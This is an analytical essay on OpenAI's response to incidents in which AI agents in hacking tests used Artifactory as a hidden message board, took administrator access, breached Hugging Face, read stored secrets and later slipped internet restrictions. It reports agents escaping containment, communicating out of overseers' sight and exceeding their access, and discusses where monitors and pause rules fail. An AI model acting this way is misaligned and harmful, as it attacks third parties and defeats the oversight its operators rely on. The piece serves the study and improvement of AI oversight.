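The evidence that would show desensitisation is missing. OpenAI's technical report doesn't say how many alerts the responders had received, what share were false, or how they had responded over time. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues doesn't provide this evidence either, because the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process were outside its scope. There may also have been other warnings. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another case, which OpenAI did not disclose until later, of agents using a website as a message board.

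The response to the June alert doesn't look much like fatigue. The responders identified the test that had caused it and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to communicate.

One kind of alert fatigue remains possible. A test of hacking skills produces activity that looks like hacking, so earlier runs may have set off many correct alerts that required no action. Responders who were used to such alerts could have investigated a new one properly and still given too little weight to what they found. A log of earlier ExploitGym alerts and the decision made on each would show whether this happened.

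### Misjudged severity

On 27 June, staff knew that agents were communicating through a service meant for something else and let the run continue. This is the clearest sign that they underestimated the danger, but the on-call staff's decision may have been reasonable given what they could see. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory only the day before, and OpenAI mentions evidence of this only in its account of 5 July.

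To tell whether the staff judged badly or lacked information, OpenAI would need their notes on what they had seen and why they let the run continue. It could then give the same material to responders who weren't involved, without revealing the outcome, and mix in alerts from runs that were harmless. If most of these responders also let the run continue, replacing the people on call would achieve little.

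Critics who know the outcome can't make that comparison. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI missed later exploits after learning that agents were targeting Artifactory. His criticism is strongest for the period after 5 July, when responders had found the administrator access. They removed shared credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had identified. That would be a good response to an ordinary software fault, but these agents had been searching for a way out and could search for another after the restart.

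OpenAI seems unsure how much blame to accept. In its technical report, it acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could".

### Separate teams and no rule for stopping

OpenAI's account more directly supports a third explanation, that different people had the warnings and nobody put them together. The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. But the on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and one team had seen an agent use it in May.

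Emails and incident tickets could show who knew what, and whether the July responders could have found the earlier reports. If the related alerts had been linked, those responders would have seen three warnings about the same service. That might not have been enough, since the responders of 27 June already knew about the message board and still saw no need to stop.

That points to a fourth explanation, which is that no rule made stopping the default. OpenAI wrote that on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required", which suggests that a run continued unless somebody argued for stopping it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so the old rules were probably vague. The response plan in force in June would show what staff had to do. Interviews could establish whether they believed they had the authority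 to stop a run, and what they expected to happen to them if they did.

The third and fourth explanations have the best support, and either could keep an attentive responder from acting, even one who had received only one alert all month. Reducing the number of alerts would not have informed the July leaders of what the May team knew, or given the on-call staff a reason to stop a run they considered acceptable.

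### Why a low alert count can mislead

OpenAI had already shown that it could monitor agents without overwhelming its reviewers with alerts. In March 2026, it described five months of monitoring the coding agents its employees use. IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from attacks OpenAI staged to test it. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

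That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to spend half an hour on each. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the system flagged one session in 20,000. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of sessions would have raised about 400,000 alerts.

But the alert count doesn't show how much the monitor missed. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 alerts concerned real misbehaviour. The monitor caught all of it if only 500 sessions contained any, but just a tenth if 5,000 did. In both cases, the reviewers would have had the same seven alerts a day, with the same precision.

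OpenAI made one check for misses and found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others that nobody had reported. This is good evidence about behaviour that people notice, but the most worrying misses are those that the monitor doesn't flag and employees don't notice. A random audit could find some of these, but even if it found no harmful sessions among 3,000 unflagged ones, by the rule of three there could still be up to 20,000 among 20 million.

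The absence of top-level alerts is similarly ambiguous, since either nothing that serious happened or the monitor failed to detect it. Reviewers also had no experience of a real top-level alert. Many of the moderate alerts came from staged attacks, so reviewers had some reason to expect that the next alarming session would be staged too.

More importantly, the March figures covered coding sessions, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in tests that the reasoning monitors didn't cover. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack.

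OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from that incident. A fairer test would use incidents that OpenAI hadn't used to improve it. Even a timely page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run.

### The 30-minute rule

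OpenAI's new procedure is meant to make staff more likely to stop an activity after an alert. When a reasoning monitor flags something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and whoever answers is allowed to end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

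In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need evidence to let a run continue, and they pause it if they are unsure.

If staff take all the time allowed by both limits, the pause comes an hour after the monitor's finding. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took more than 11 hours to go from first obtaining confidential data at Hugging Face to running commands on its servers. It would be far too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in a second, so the rule can't replace permission prompts or automatic blocks on such actions.

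A faster response might also have limited the harm to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. If it had paged staff at once and they had followed the new rule, they would have paused the runs by 12:33. Instead, staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, after agents had read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems at about 14:43. But responders linked the alert to ExploitGym only after investigating, and they can't pause the right activity until they have identified it. OpenAI is therefore also building tools to find and halt whole classes of tests.

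OpenAI's rule lets staff carry on if an alert is a "false positive", a term with two meanings. Strictly, it means an incorrect alert, so staff would have had to pause after the correct alert of 27 June. But security analysts often also use it for a correct alert about legitimate behaviour, and a network scan during a hacking test could easily seem to fit. IANS recommends that companies define in advance which behaviour counts as an incident, including scanning, unauthorised access and attempts to bypass controls. OpenAI's rule needs such a definition. Otherwise, staff can dismiss an alert without showing that it was wrong.

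### What frequent false pages would cost

A rule that stops work in case of doubt is cheap when severe alerts are rare. Suppose staff can clear 80% of false pages within 30 minutes, and each of the rest pauses a training run for six hours. If the pauses don't overlap, a run that operates around the clock loses this much time:

| False pages a week | Pages that lead to a pause | Hours lost | Share of the week |
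|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 4% |
| 20 | 4 | 24 | 14% |
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 71% |

At 100 false pages a week, staff would get one about every 100 minutes, day and night. Alert fatigue could then become a problem for OpenAI, even if it wasn't one in June. A tired responder could follow the rule by pausing every time, but researchers who were losing their runs would soon complain. It would be easier to call alerts false after a quick look. The company might also raise the threshold for paging, but it would then miss more real problems.

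OpenAI's pause rule can be sound even if a high share of pages are false. A pause, like checking an alert, is worthwhile when the expected harm it averts exceeds its cost. If staff still see a 5% chance that the alert is real after 30 minutes, and a pause would cost $50,000, pausing is worthwhile if a real incident would cause more than $1 million in harm that the pause would avert. An attack on another company could easily exceed that, but an agent cheating on a single test question would not, so OpenAI is right to limit the rule to the most severe alerts.

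The number of false pages probably depends on the kind of work. Judging by the March figures, severe alerts are very rare in ordinary coding. Hacking tests, in which agents try to break into systems, could produce many more. OpenAI gave no figures for false pages when it announced the rule. It could count them by running the monitor on each type of test for a few weeks without paging anyone, provided this didn't leave dangerous tests unprotected.

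One safeguard is to require staff to cite specific evidence before dismissing an alert, such as a log showing that the connection never left the test environment. A second person could then review a sample of dismissals, including some of planted alerts that staff should not have dismissed.

### The first test, in September

Less than a month after OpenAI announced the rule, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes on 20 September, and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should have followed failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

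The notification therefore reached staff, but they did not pause the run right away. It isn't clear how severe OpenAI considered the alert, but unauthorised internet access looks like the kind of security boundary breach the rule was meant for. If the rule applied, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner.

Desensitisation is again a poor explanation, since somebody responded within three minutes. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the failure of the automatic shutdown led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff may have assumed that the system would have stopped the run if the alert had been serious enough, which would be a form of reliance.

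The incident also shows a weakness in OpenAI's rule, which calls for a pause when staff are in doubt but lets the run continue if nobody pauses it. In August, the company said it was working on a system that would end a test if the people it paged didn't respond. That wouldn't necessarily have helped here, because somebody did respond. To cover this case, the system would have to end the test unless someone recorded in time why the alert was false.

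The agent seems to have done little harm, but OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since it announced tighter security in August. Most of the other incidents that came to light in September had happened before OpenAI shut down the July attack, so they didn't test the new rule. A possible exception is an attempt to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. The research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have been responsible, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by 26 September.

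Companies can test such a rule by planting a harmless boundary breach in a run and timing how long the run takes to stop after the alert. In some drills, they should switch off the automatic shutdown without telling the staff on call. OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to start stopping the runs in July and about two and a half hours to stop one in September, when the alert gave them a clearer target. A drill would have exposed the failure on 20 September if it had ended only when the run stopped, but would have counted as a success if it had ended when somebody acknowledged the alert.
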